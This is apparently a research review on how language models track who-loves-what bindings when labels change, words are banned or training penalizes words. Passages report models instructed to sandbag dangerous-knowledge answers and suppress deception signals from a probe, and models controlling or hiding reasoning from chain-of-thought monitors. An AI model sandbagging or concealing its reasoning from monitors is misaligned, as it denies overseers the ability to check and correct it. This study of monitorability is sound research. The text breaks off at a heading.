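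Exchanging activations between labels can give misleading results. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of patch produce activations outside the range that a model produces naturally. These can switch on pathways that the model doesn't normally use and still give the answer the researchers expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that patching also becomes harder to interpret as the two activations get further apart. "Ann" and "the baker" probably differ more than "Ann" and "Carol" do, so an exchange could fail because of this mismatch rather than because a tag is missing. A useful control would copy "the baker" from a text that had used this phrase from the start, where its tag should be ordinary. If that exchange fails too, the original failure is only weak evidence about the binding.

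### Using an old probe on a retrained model

Training with a penalty changes a model's weights, so a probe trained beforehand has to work on a model with different weights. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) has a sensible procedure for this. It trains probes to measure beliefs in the unmodified model, checks them on new data, and applies them unchanged to fine-tuned versions only if they pass.

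If the old probe then fails, the information may have moved instead of disappearing. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones and applied them to two later versions of each. Further training had rotated the relevant direction by 17° to 35°, but the probes still worked almost as well. On the set of prompts used to train them, their scores changed by −0.011 to +0.027, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is plausible because a vector turned by 35° still has about 82% of its length along the old direction.

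Probes transfer better at some tokens than at others. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studies information about authorship, found that probes lost little accuracy at a text's tokens but transferred only partly at the token where the model forms its answer. A probe for Ann's tag could therefore keep working at "Ann loves pie" and fail at the end of the question, even if the model still had the information in both places. Training a second probe on the new model would help show whether the information was missing or had only moved.

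But a newly trained probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3 8B, each to keep one of five words secret. A probe identified the secret word with over 98% accuracy, even when the copies were answering unrelated questions such as sums. However, the probe's training and test data both included activations from the same copies. Fine-tuning can leave a recognisable signature throughout a model, so the probe may have learned to recognise each copy and match it to its word.

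Bersia and Gaintseva point out this weakness. They also trained probes on copies with one kind of fine-tuning and tested them on copies with another. They report that the probes transferred, but this check left out the unrelated questions. A study of binding could avoid the problem by keeping some retrained models entirely for testing and varying who loves what within each model. A probe that only detected which model it was applied to could not then predict whether the baker loved pie or jam.

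## Do different labels for the same thing lead to the same internal representation?

A new label can change a model's activations even when nobody discourages use of the old one. Writers often change labels in ordinary text, for example from "Barack Obama" to "Obama" to "the former president".

A new label could affect either the content vector or the tag in Feng and Steinhardt's formula. Research on relabelled inputs has mostly examined the content, or only the model's answers, so it provides only indirect evidence about the tag.

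### Several names for one entity

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested whether activations group mentions by the entity they refer to. They used GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They took the activation at the last token of each mention in sentences about known people, places and organisations. These models can't use later words when processing a mention, so they were given every sentence twice, and the activation was taken from the second copy, after the model had processed the whole sentence once.

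They then drew a cluster around the average of each entity's activations. They measured what share of the activations in the cluster belonged to that entity, and what share of the entity's activations fell inside the cluster. The combined score is 1 if the cluster contains all of the entity's activations and no others.

When one name could refer to several entities, such as "Georgia" the country and "Georgia" the US state, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9. In Llama 2 7B, the activations for the two Georgias are mixed before the first layer but clearly separated by layer 8.

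For renaming, the opposite case matters more, where one entity has several names. "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are the same team. Here the models scored between 0.66 and 0.8. (The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because the researchers grouped the data by name in one test and by entity in the other.)

The scores depended on how different the names looked. Sakata and colleagues measured this by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other and dividing by the length of the longer name. Turning "Obama" into "Barack Obama" takes seven insertions, and the longer name has 12 characters, so the difference is 7/12, or 0.58. For an entity with more than two names, they averaged over all pairs. Every model did notably worse when the difference exceeded 0.8. For example, Llama 2 7B scored only 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known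 as Taugrés.

By this measure, "Ann" and "the baker" differ by at least 0.89. They are also a harder pair because the model can learn that Ann is the baker only from the text at hand, whereas it can learn from its training data that Taugrés and Saski Baskonia are the same team.

The result also depends on the layer. For entities with several names, Llama 2 7B's score rose from 0.3 before the first layer to 0.81 at layer 8, then fell again in later layers. The researchers suggest that predicting the next word interferes there. Comparing two labels in the last layers could therefore miss a similarity that exists in earlier layers.

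In a space with thousands of dimensions, even random vectors get a nearly perfect score. The researchers therefore reduced the activations to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which picks out the directions that best separate known groups. Llama 2 7B still scored 0.90 across the whole dataset, only 3% less than with all 4,096 dimensions. This shows that a small part of the activation identifies the entity, though the rest could still vary with the name.

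### Can the model reproduce the name it saw?

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of a name a model can recover from one activation. They took the activation at the last token of a name, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower", and gave it to the model with a trained vector that prompts the model to write out the full name. They trained one vector for each layer and did not change the model's weights.

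The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, although most names had at least two tokens. Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences used in place of names. The model therefore seems to treat names as units rather than just storing the last few tokens.

The 65% could mean that the activation encodes the wording used in the text, or that it encodes only the entity and the model then writes that entity's usual name. Two findings fit the second explanation. Names that were common in the training data were easier to recover whatever their length, and the wrong answers usually had a similar meaning to the right ones. But the scoring can't show which explanation is right, because it counts "New York City" as wrong if the text had "NYC". A direct test would compare what the model writes from the activation at "NYC" with what it writes from the activation at "New York City".

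Phi-2's score rose from 64% to 93% when it could also attend to the original text. So the activation at the last token often lacks the full name, and the model copies the missing part from the text. A model could therefore still write "Ben" even if later activations no longer encoded that name, as long as "Ben" remained in the text.

### Descriptions that never use the name

A text can also refer to something by describing it. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) studied what happens in three small models when a description leaves out the name. The test used 200 concrete nouns, each with a description and a paraphrase, and 177 also had a dictionary definition. The prompts ended with "called", so the next word should be the name.

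The first measure compared the activation at "called" with the activation at the end of the name in a separate sentence that contained no description. It made the same comparison for ten other names that were about equally familiar to the model. The score is 1 if the right name is the closest match, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Guessing would average 0.27.

The second measure used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a different prompt to make the model put its content into words.

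The third method was activation patching. Cárdenas Piepereit copied the activation at "called" into a prompt whose description said only "this object", then measured the change in the log-probability of the right name. For comparison, Cárdenas Piepereit also patched in activations from descriptions of other objects, some unrelated and one similar. The changes are given in nats, and a gain of one nat makes the name about 2.7 times as likely.

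The table gives the results for the main set of descriptions. In the last two columns, the first number is the gain over unrelated objects and the second is the gain over the similar object.

| Model | Similarity, best layer | Patchscopes, best layer | Patch halfway through the model | Patch three-quarters through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.11 / −0.02 | 4.58 / 0.70 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.06 / −0.01 | 5.73 / 0.81 |
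| Phi-3-mini | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.15 / −0.20 | 13.11 / 4.28 |

The similarity scores are high, but the Patchscopes scores are close to chance. Patching a single token had almost no effect halfway through the model but a large effect in later layers.

Another version of the patch copied the activations at every token of the description. Halfway through the model, this raised the name's log-probability by 6.8 to 16.6 nats compared with unrelated descriptions. As Cárdenas Piepereit points out, this is close to pasting in the description itself, so a large gain is almost guaranteed. The comparison with a similar object is more informative, and its gain was 0.8 to 3.9 nats. Together, the patches suggest that information about the object is still spread across the description in the middle layers and only later reaches the last token in a form that can produce the name.

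The high similarity scores do not seem to come only from the model being about to write the name. When Cárdenas Piepereit removed the directions most closely tied to the name's own tokens, the best scores fell by less than 0.02. The logit lens also lagged behind the similarity score, at 0.39 compared with 0.82 three-quarters of the way through SmolLM2.

Another test, which used no naming prompt, addresses the effect of wording most directly. It averaged the activations over each description and checked whether the closest match among all 200 paraphrases was the paraphrase of the same object. On the same kind of scale, the models averaged 0.70, 0.84 and 0.86 in their middle layers, while word vectors that ignore context scored between 0.26 and 0.33. The descriptions and paraphrases shared few words, so the matches depended largely on meaning.

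Sometimes a model failed to name an object but still picked the right description from a list. In Phi-3, descriptions and paraphrases of these objects matched about as well as those of comparable objects it could name (0.87 against 0.83). In SmolLM2 they matched less well (0.78 against 0.93), but this difference did not hold up in further checks. At least in Phi-3, failure to name an object is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

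Translation offers a similar comparison, since "apple" and "Apfel" are two labels for the same fruit. Cárdenas Piepereit cites a 2025 study in which Clément Dumas and colleagues patched activations between translation prompts. They argued that models represent a concept separately from the language they will write it in. If so, two words with no letters in common could share much of their internal representation. But a model has had many chances during training to learn that the two words are equivalent, which it hasn't had with a label that someone invents in a prompt.

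### Does the same circuit handle both labels?

A model could produce similar activations for two labels while using different components to process them. Researchers study this by looking for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task.

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compares circuits for different versions of the same task. In one task, the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The relabelled version replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". In another task, the model has to report which object is in which box. One version labels the boxes with letters, as in "box D", and the other with colours, as in "purple box".

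For each version, they kept the 5% of connections that mattered most. They measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. They also measured how well a circuit C reproduces the behaviour of the full model G:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is how strongly the right answer beats a wrong one, and ∅ is the model with the whole circuit disabled. A faithfulness of 100% means the circuit does as well as the full model.

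| Change of label | Model | Overlap | Tested on new labels: new circuit / old circuit | Tested on old labels: old circuit / new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names to "Person X" | GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 83% / 56% | 73% / 60% |
| Names to "Person X" | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 92% / 78% | 90% / 79% |
| Names to "Person X" | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 84% / 76% | 93% / 66% |
| Box letters to colours | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 83% / 73% | 65% / 68% |
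| Box letters to colours | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | too unstable to compare | too unstable to compare |

For comparison, two circuits from separate halves of the same data had an overlap of 0.58, and two random sets of connections had an overlap of 0.026. Since the circuits are equal in size, an overlap of 0.30 means they share just under half of their connections, and 0.58 means they share almost three-quarters.

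When Rai and colleagues replaced the names, the loss from using the other version's circuit exceeded the measurement noise in both directions and in all three models. This change also produced the lowest overlap of any they made to the task. Switching from active to passive and adding a third person both had less effect. The models were still between 99.8% and 100% accurate with "Person X", so their answers did not reveal the difference.

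The new labels also changed the form of the text. "Person X" adds a word that is the same for everyone, and the prompt ends with "Person", so the model only has to supply a letter. A colour comes before "box", while a letter comes after it. Part of the difference between circuits may therefore lie in how the model processes and writes the labels, or in lexical retrieval, which starts from the word in the question, rather than in the link between entity and attribute. The old circuits still reproduced most of the behaviour under the new labels.

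The box task is closer to binding, and its results better support a shared mechanism. In Llama, the circuit for letters fell 10 points short on colours, about the size of the noise. The circuit for colours did slightly better on letters than the circuit for letters did.

### Renamed variables in mathematics

The name of a variable shouldn't matter in mathematics. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) renamed the variables in 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, and made four versions of each problem. The first version used descriptive names, such as "radius" for a radius r. The second used unrelated words, such as "monument". The third used misleading names, such as "surfacearea" for a volume V, and the fourth used meaningless strings, such as "qzxwvtnp".

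Across 18 models, the newest from 2025, no kind of renaming lowered accuracy by more than 5.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 78.4% of the original problems, 75.2% with descriptive names and 72.9% with meaningless ones. OpenAI's o3 did slightly better with descriptive names than with the originals. By contrast, changing a problem's setting while keeping the method of proof lowered accuracy by a median of 10.3 points.

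These net changes are small, but many problems went from solved to failed, and many others from failed to solved. Of the problems that models solved with the original names, they failed 35.7% when the names were meaningless. But they also failed 30.0% when the names were descriptive, so obscure names can't account for most of the failures. Each model attempted each version only once, and some of the failures are probably due to ordinary variation between attempts.

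Meaningless names also lowered the accuracy of a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 58.8% to 47.1% on a sample of 85 problems. With descriptive names, its accuracy fell by 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Hao and colleagues present renaming as a test of whether a model keeps each name attached to its mathematical role, but one of their experiments suggests that something else also goes wrong. They took problems that a model had solved originally but failed after renaming, and gave the model the beginning of a correct solution written with the new names. The beginning of an expert's solution helped. In 90 cases the model succeeded only with it, and in 28 only without it. The beginning of the model's own earlier solution, with the names replaced, made no clear difference. Both used the new names correctly, so we would expect both to help if the model's main difficulty were remembering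 what each name stood for.

### Renamed identifiers in code

Programs contain names for variables, functions and larger units called classes. The meanings of these names help people understand a program but don't affect how it runs. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) changed the names without changing what the programs did.

In one example, GPT-4o summarised a program that implements the game Minesweeper. It identified the game when the program had its original names, but when the names were obscured it described changes to a grid line by line and never mentioned Minesweeper. Across a set of realistic programs, its score for summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. The original names contained information about each program's purpose, which the models had to infer once the names were gone, so the worse summaries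 don't necessarily mean that the models lost track of anything.

Predicting a program's output is a fairer test, since the names don't affect the output. Accuracy still fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on the realistic programs and from 85.4% to 71.2% on programs from coding competitions. The second drop is more surprising because variable names in the competition programs are typically about two characters long, so they carried little meaning to begin with.

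Le and colleagues conclude that familiar names help models recall programs they have memorised. The new names may also have caused errors because they were harder to tell apart. They included numbered placeholders such as "var1" and "var2" and strings that look almost identical. Enouen and Galhotra found that models retrieve the wrong item more often when labels share words, and similar-looking identifiers could cause the same kind of mistake. Deciding between these explanations would require looking at the activations, for instance to see whether the model retrieves the value of the wrong variable.

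### A model built to ignore names

One response is to design a model that renaming can't affect. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, did this for logic problems, where the symbols have no meaning of their own. For example, a model has to find values that make the formula "a and not b" true, which are a = true and b = false. Replacing a with c gives the same problem.

They first measured how much names affect existing models. They gave a model many renamed versions of a formula, translated its answers back into the original symbols, and counted how many different answers it had given:

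consistency = 1 − (different answers − 1) / (renamed versions − 1)

GPT-5.2 was correct on 99.7% of the formulas, but its consistency was 43% for formulas with three symbols and 1% for formulas with five. Five symbols can be rearranged in 120 ways, so 1% corresponds to about 119 different answers. These low scores overstate the problem because many formulas have several correct answers, so a model can give different answers and still be right every time. The measure also counts ordinary variation between runs as inconsistency.

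The new design makes one copy of the input for each symbol. In the copy for a, every a gets a vector that means "this symbol", and all other symbols get a vector that means "another symbol". The same weights process every copy, and attention to a combined version lets information pass between the copies. Renaming a as c changes only which copy goes with which name. Işık and Li prove that the answer must be the same apart from the new name.

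The design also prevented a shortcut. The researchers trained models on data in which the symbols always first appeared in the answers in the same order. A standard transformer then solved only 41.6% of ordinary test formulas, compared with 95.6% after normal training, so it had evidently learned to rely on that order. A model with the new design solved 98.0%.

This method would be hard to use for people in a story. The tests used at most ten symbols, and each additional symbol requires more computation. The model also can't introduce a symbol that wasn't in its input, so it couldn't start calling Ben "B". Finally, the method treats names as meaningless, which is right for variables, but a label like "the baker" contains information about the person.

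### How independent of the label is the representation?

The answer seems to depend on where the model learned that two labels are equivalent. If it learned this in training, as with a team's two names, the labels' representations share much of their content by the early or middle layers. Descriptions of objects are also in this group, because a model can use what it already knows about teapots to recognise one from its description. These results are weaker evidence about Ann and the baker, because the model has to work out from a single text that they are the same person.

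The tests with mathematics, code and circuits have a different limitation. They replaced a label everywhere, so the model could build its bindings under the new label from the start and never had to connect it to the old one. The modest losses in accuracy therefore can't come from a failure to make that connection. When a text switches from "Ann" to "the baker" partway through, the model has to connect the two labels and could make additional mistakes in doing so. None of these experiments traced a tag from one label to the other, so we can't tell from them which of the four possible outcomes would follow such a switch.

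These results show that a study of training penalties would need to control for the effect of the labels. If a penalised model makes a few more mistakes or relies on a somewhat different circuit, the new labels alone might be responsible. The researchers would have to give an unpenalised model the same labels in its input and see how much of the difference between the two models remains.

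## When a model is told to avoid a word, does the concept stay active inside?

An instruction such as "Don't mention Ben" puts "Ben" into the model's activations. The concept could fade once the model has processed the instruction, or stay active while the model avoids the word. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, used probes to look for the concept. The title refers to a 1987 psychology study by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, who found that telling people not to think about a white bear can make the thought harder to avoid.

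### The white bear experiments

Ramnauth and Scassellati chose 17 concepts, including white bears, knives, passwords and self-harm, and wrote eight prompts for each, with five versions of every prompt. In one white bear prompt, the first version is only a request for a description of an arctic environment. The other four each add an instruction to include a white bear, not to mention one, not to mention or allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", or not to mention flowers. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B.

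For each concept and layer, the researchers trained a probe to separate sentences that contain the concept from similar ones that don't. A sentence about a white bear crossing a frozen landscape might be paired with one about a seal on a frozen shore. On new examples, the probes' average AUC was 0.86 using the last token's activation and 0.92 using the average activation over all tokens. (An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The researchers then applied the probes to the five versions of each prompt. They excluded cases in which the model was told to avoid the concept but named it anyway.

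The table gives average probe scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Each column shows the layer where the ban raised the score most relative to the prompt with nothing added.

| Added to the prompt | Last token, layer 3 | Average of all tokens, layer 1 | Tokens related to the concept, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.389 | 0.160 | 0.073 |
| Request to include the concept | 0.366 | 0.761 | 0.873 |
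| Ban on the concept | 0.667 | 0.792 | 0.883 |
| Ban on a description of it | 0.604 | 0.664 | 0.556 |

The ban raised the score by 0.278 at the last token and by 0.632 in the average over all tokens. At the last token, the rise peaked within roughly the first four layers and then shrank, while in the average it lasted through almost the whole model. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that processing the instruction briefly makes the concept more accessible, and that later layers weaken it as the model moves towards an answer that obeys the ban.

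Across most layers and measurements, asking the model to include the concept gave the highest scores, banning it gave somewhat lower ones, and the plain prompt gave by far the lowest. The results don't show a white bear effect in the full psychological sense, which would require a ban to activate the concept more than a request to include it.

### How much of this is just reading the instruction?

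Only the prompt with the ban mentions a white bear, so a probe could separate it from the plain prompt by detecting the words "white bear" in the instruction. Several results suggest that this explains much of the difference.

The clearest evidence comes from the tokens related to the concept. At layer 0, before attention has moved any information between tokens, the probe's score was 0.802 when the model was told to avoid the concept, compared with 0.219 for the plain prompt. The score was also exactly 0.802 when the model was told to include the concept. Activations at that layer contain little more than the words themselves, so the probe must be detecting those. In the later layers reported, the score under the ban was never more than 0.074 below the score under the request. The model seems to encode "white bear" in much the same way whether it is told to include the concept or avoid it.

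The rise at the last token has a different weakness, because word order could explain it. At layer 3, the request to include a white bear scored slightly lower than the plain prompt, even though the request names the concept. In the researchers' example, the ban ends with "white bear", so the last token comes right after those words. In the request, the phrase "in the description" comes between them. Early layers may have passed information from nearby words to the last token. If so, the 0.278 would be weak evidence about suppression.

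Ramnauth and Scassellati included the ban on a description because they anticipated part of this objection. This ban also raised the score, by as much as 0.529 in the last layer of Llama. They repeated this test on two other models, averaging the activations over all tokens. The table shows the probe scores averaged over layers.

| Model | Nothing added | Ban on a description | Request to include the concept |
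|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 |

This shows that the probes work without the exact name. But the description is still in the prompt, and a model that interprets it correctly will represent a white bear whether or not the prompt forbids one. Cárdenas Piepereit found that descriptions alone can produce activations similar to those of the thing they describe. Some of the effect may not depend on interpreting the description at all. In Mistral the rise was largest at layer 0, where the model has not yet combined "white", "mammal" and "arctic" into one concept, so the probe was probably responding to related words.

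A better comparison would keep the words "white bear" in the prompt but remove the ban, for example by saying that the description may or may not include a white bear. Researchers could also read the activations only at the tokens the model writes after the instruction.

### Attention and the finished text

The researchers expected the model to attend more to the concept's tokens when told to avoid the concept than when asked to include it. On average it attended less, giving those tokens about 1.0% of its attention under the ban and 1.2% under the request. Some individual heads did behave as expected, including one in layer 14 that gave the tokens 6.8 percentage points more attention under the ban. Word order could also contribute, because a head that favours recent tokens will attend more to a concept at the end of the prompt. The average difference between this ban and a ban on something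 unrelated was indistinguishable from chance, but that test had only seven pairs of prompts.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured how similar in meaning each of the model's outputs was to the concept, even if the output never named it.

| Added to the prompt | Outputs analysed | Outputs naming the concept | Similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 408 | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Request to include the concept | 408 | 48.3% | 0.395 |
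| Ban on the concept | 375 | 0% | 0.284 |
| Ban on a description of it | 380 | 0% | 0.282 |
| Ban on something unrelated | 408 | 12.3% | 0.299 |

The zeros probably result from the exclusions rather than from perfect compliance. The prompt banning the concept has 33 fewer outputs than the plain prompt. If the model named the concept in all 33 missing outputs, it broke the ban 8.1% of the time, not much below the 10.0% rate for prompts with no rule. When asked to include the concept, it did so in fewer than half of the outputs, so it followed neither instruction closely.

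Ramnauth and Scassellati describe the small rise in similarity over the plain prompt, 0.012 in matched comparisons, as a leak of the forbidden concept into the text. For instance, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. But outputs were closer still to the concept, by about the same margin, when the model was told to avoid something unrelated. That comparison isn't quite fair, because some outputs under the unrelated ban name the concept. Still, a difference this small, whose sign depends on the control, is weak evidence of a leak.

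The researchers acknowledge that their results are correlational. They suggest that a model may have to keep a concept active to check that it isn't writing about that concept, but they did not test this by changing the activations. One test would be to erase the concept's direction while the model writes. If the banned word then appeared more often, that would mean the model had been using that information to avoid the word.

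### Thinking about a word on request

Another kind of experiment avoids the problem caused by the words in the instruction. Jack Lindsey first ran it on Anthropic's Claude models in 2025, and a replication in July 2026 extended it to 14 open models with 0.27 to 235 billion parameters.

The prompt asks the model to write a given sentence. One version also tells it to think about an unrelated word, such as "mirrors", while writing, and the other tells it not to. The researchers supply the sentence as the model's response, so its tokens are identical in both cases. They then measure how closely the activations at those tokens align with a vector for mirrors, estimated from a separate prompt that asks the model to talk about mirrors. Both instructions contain the word, so its presence in the prompt can't explain a difference in alignment.

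All 14 models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. When told not to, they represented it about as weakly as random unrelated words, though often slightly more strongly. The gap between the two conditions usually opened in the second half of the layers and showed no clear trend with model size. It was much smaller when the models were only told that the thing the word names did or did not exist, so the effect does not come from negation alone.

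In this task, therefore, an instruction not to think about something leaves little trace of that thing at the tokens the model writes. That fits the idea that the high scores in the white bear study came largely from the instruction. But a model can ignore mirrors and still copy a sentence, whereas a model that has to answer a question about Ben without naming him can't ignore Ben in the same way.

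The replication also tested whether models could suppress information they did need. The researchers told Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B to deliberately give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. They also told the models that a probe was looking for signs of deception in their activations, and asked them to suppress those signs. The models still decided to give a wrong answer in more than 90% of cases, and the probe worked about as well as before. So a model that can keep the concept of mirrors out of its activations can't necessarily do the same with something it is actively doing. This gives some reason to expect bindings to survive such an instruction, but deception is a very different kind of information from a link between a person and a food.

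### A concept can be present without its binding

All of these experiments measure how strongly a model represents a concept. None gave the model two entities and checked which attribute it bound to each.

Suppose we add "Don't mention Ben" to "Ann loves pie, Ben loves jam" and also to "Ann loves jam, Ben loves pie". Probes for Ben and for jam should both respond to each text. Each probe could give the same score on both texts, even though Ben loves jam in only one of them. Both probes could still detect their concepts if the model lost track of who loved what.

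To test the binding, researchers could ask what the second person loves, with and without the ban on "Ben", and swap the tags at "pie" and "jam" each time. If the swap reversed the answers as often with the ban as without it, the ban would not have changed how much the model relied on those tags. They should also try placing the ban before the facts and then after them.

### Avoiding a word in the chain of thought

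For a long time, reasoning models were bad at following instructions about their chain of thought. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that many models often failed to follow instructions in their reasoning, even though they appeared to follow them in their answers.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, an evaluation with more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought. Some instructions ban keywords relevant to the problem, so a model might have to solve a chemistry problem without using the word "moles". Others require lowercase letters or a particular word at the end of every sentence. Across all instruction types, the 13 models tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking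 the rule, but continued anyway.

Models complied less when they reasoned for longer. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance slightly. OpenAI considered the low compliance rates good news for safety, since a model that can't control its chain of thought can't easily hide anything there.

A small pilot in May 2026 used 150 of these problems to test whether a model that avoids a word also avoids its meaning. It counted synonyms of the banned word as violations too. By that standard, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super never produced a chain of thought without a violation, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B produced only 14. Violations typically began within the first 2% of the reasoning.

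The pilot first replaced any banned words and close synonyms with a placeholder. It then used a separate, much smaller model to turn each sentence into a vector, and measured how far that vector was from one for the banned concept. In the 14 clean texts, the closest sentence was on average about 0.78 away. Sentences without the banned terms were usually about 0.89 or 0.90 away, so the clean texts seemed to approach the concept without naming it.

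However, this compares the distance of the closest sentence in each text with an average over many sentences, and the closest will nearly always be lower. The average distance in the clean texts was about 0.90, which is not unusually close. The banned words were also central to the problems, so any sensible solution would come near them in meaning. The choice of problem explained around 90% of the variation in average distance, and the instruction explained less than half a percent. Most importantly, all the vectors came from the finished text, so the pilot provides no evidence about GPT-OSS's activations.

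Newer models are much better at controlling what they write. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three models on the question-answering parts of CoT-Control. It compares chains of thought of similar length, since longer ones are harder to control. The figures below are for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
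| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures also combine eight kinds of instruction, so they don't give the rate for avoiding words alone, but the increase appeared in all eight. An instruction to reason about Ben without writing "Ben" would probably have failed with most models at the start of 2026, but is now much more likely to work.

In one example from the system card, the instruction went further than avoiding a word. Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, but it still answered correctly. The model must have retrieved the name without writing any reasoning about it.

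OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can do this when a problem requires written reasoning. Remembering a fact doesn't require it, and neither does finding out who loves jam in a two-sentence text, so a model like Astra could presumably answer a question about Ben without referring to him under any label in its chain of thought. The binding would then have to be in the activations, because the model couldn't retrieve it from the written reasoning.

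How well a model follows such instructions also depends on its training. In OpenAI's March tests, a version of OLMo 3 7B became more than ten times worse at following them during reinforcement learning on mathematics. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can improve this ability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that fine-tuning could also improve it, with some of the largest gains on instructions to avoid particular words.

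## What happens inside when training changes the words a model uses?

Training changes the weights that produce every activation, so training a model to write differently could also change how it binds entities to attributes. The earliest evidence comes from models that developers fine-tuned for purposes other than changing how the models refer to things.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was fine-tuned on users' conversations with a chatbot, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic problems. Goat's fine-tuning trained only a small add-on to the weights, while FLoat's changed the weights themselves. All four are early models and small by today's standards.

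Each text described seven objects in seven lettered boxes, and the model had to complete a phrase such as "Box F contains the". The text used the opposite order, as in "The apple is in Box F", so the model couldn't answer by finding a matching phrase and copying what came next.

In Llama, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads that could do the task alone. Some heads carry the position of the right object to the end of the prompt, and others use that position to fetch the object's name. The researchers then kept the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models and replaced the output of every other head with an average.

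| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, the 72 heads | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | (not fine-tuned) | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with an add-on | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, without an add-on | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Guessing would score 14%, and random sets of heads scored at most 1%. Training on sums had made the models better at tracking boxes, and most of that ability still depended on the original heads. A new search in Goat and FLoat found larger circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original ones. The added heads had the same functions as the original ones.

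Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find out which step had improved. The method runs two models on the same text and copies the output of a component in one model into the same component in the other, whereas ordinary patching runs one model on two texts. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object from Goat or FLoat into Llama raised Llama's performance to the fine-tuned models' level, and copying the output of the heads that carry the position also helped substantially. Llama could not have used these outputs if arithmetic training had moved the information to new directions.

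This result most resembles an unchanged record, one of the four possible outcomes of a change of name. But the training didn't discourage any word, and every box kept its letter, so the models never had to connect a new label to an old one. The method is more useful here than the result. Researchers could run a model on "Ann loves pie, Ben loves jam" before and after training that penalizes a word, then copy the activations at "pie" and "jam" from the later model into the earlier one. If the earlier model could still use them to answer who loves what, the penalty would have left the record in a compatible form.

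Other kinds of training change the binding mechanism itself. In *Seeing to Generalize*, image training caused a small transformer that matched coloured shapes to labels to switch from binding by position to binding by content. The model kept the new method when text examples returned. Its accuracy on lists longer than any in its training rose from 37.2% to 69.5%. It had been perfect from the start on lists of up to eight objects, so its accuracy on those lists could not have revealed the change.

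A probe could reveal a change in how the model binds, but the result would be easy to misread. Before the image training, the activation at the word for a shape contained little information about the shape's colour. Afterwards, a probe could easily read the colour there. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model had not bound the colour to the shape, but it was already answering correctly by matching positions. If a probe starts or stops working after a penalty, that could likewise mean that the model binds differently, rather than that it has started or stopped binding.

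The effect was smaller in full-sized models. The ratio of content-based to positional retrieval rose from 1.82 in Qwen3 to 2.46 in its vision version, but only from 1.22 to 1.28 for Qwen2.5. In the small models, the details also varied with the image encoder and even with the random numbers at the start of training, so two models trained under the same penalty might end up with different mechanisms.

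### Reasoning in a cipher

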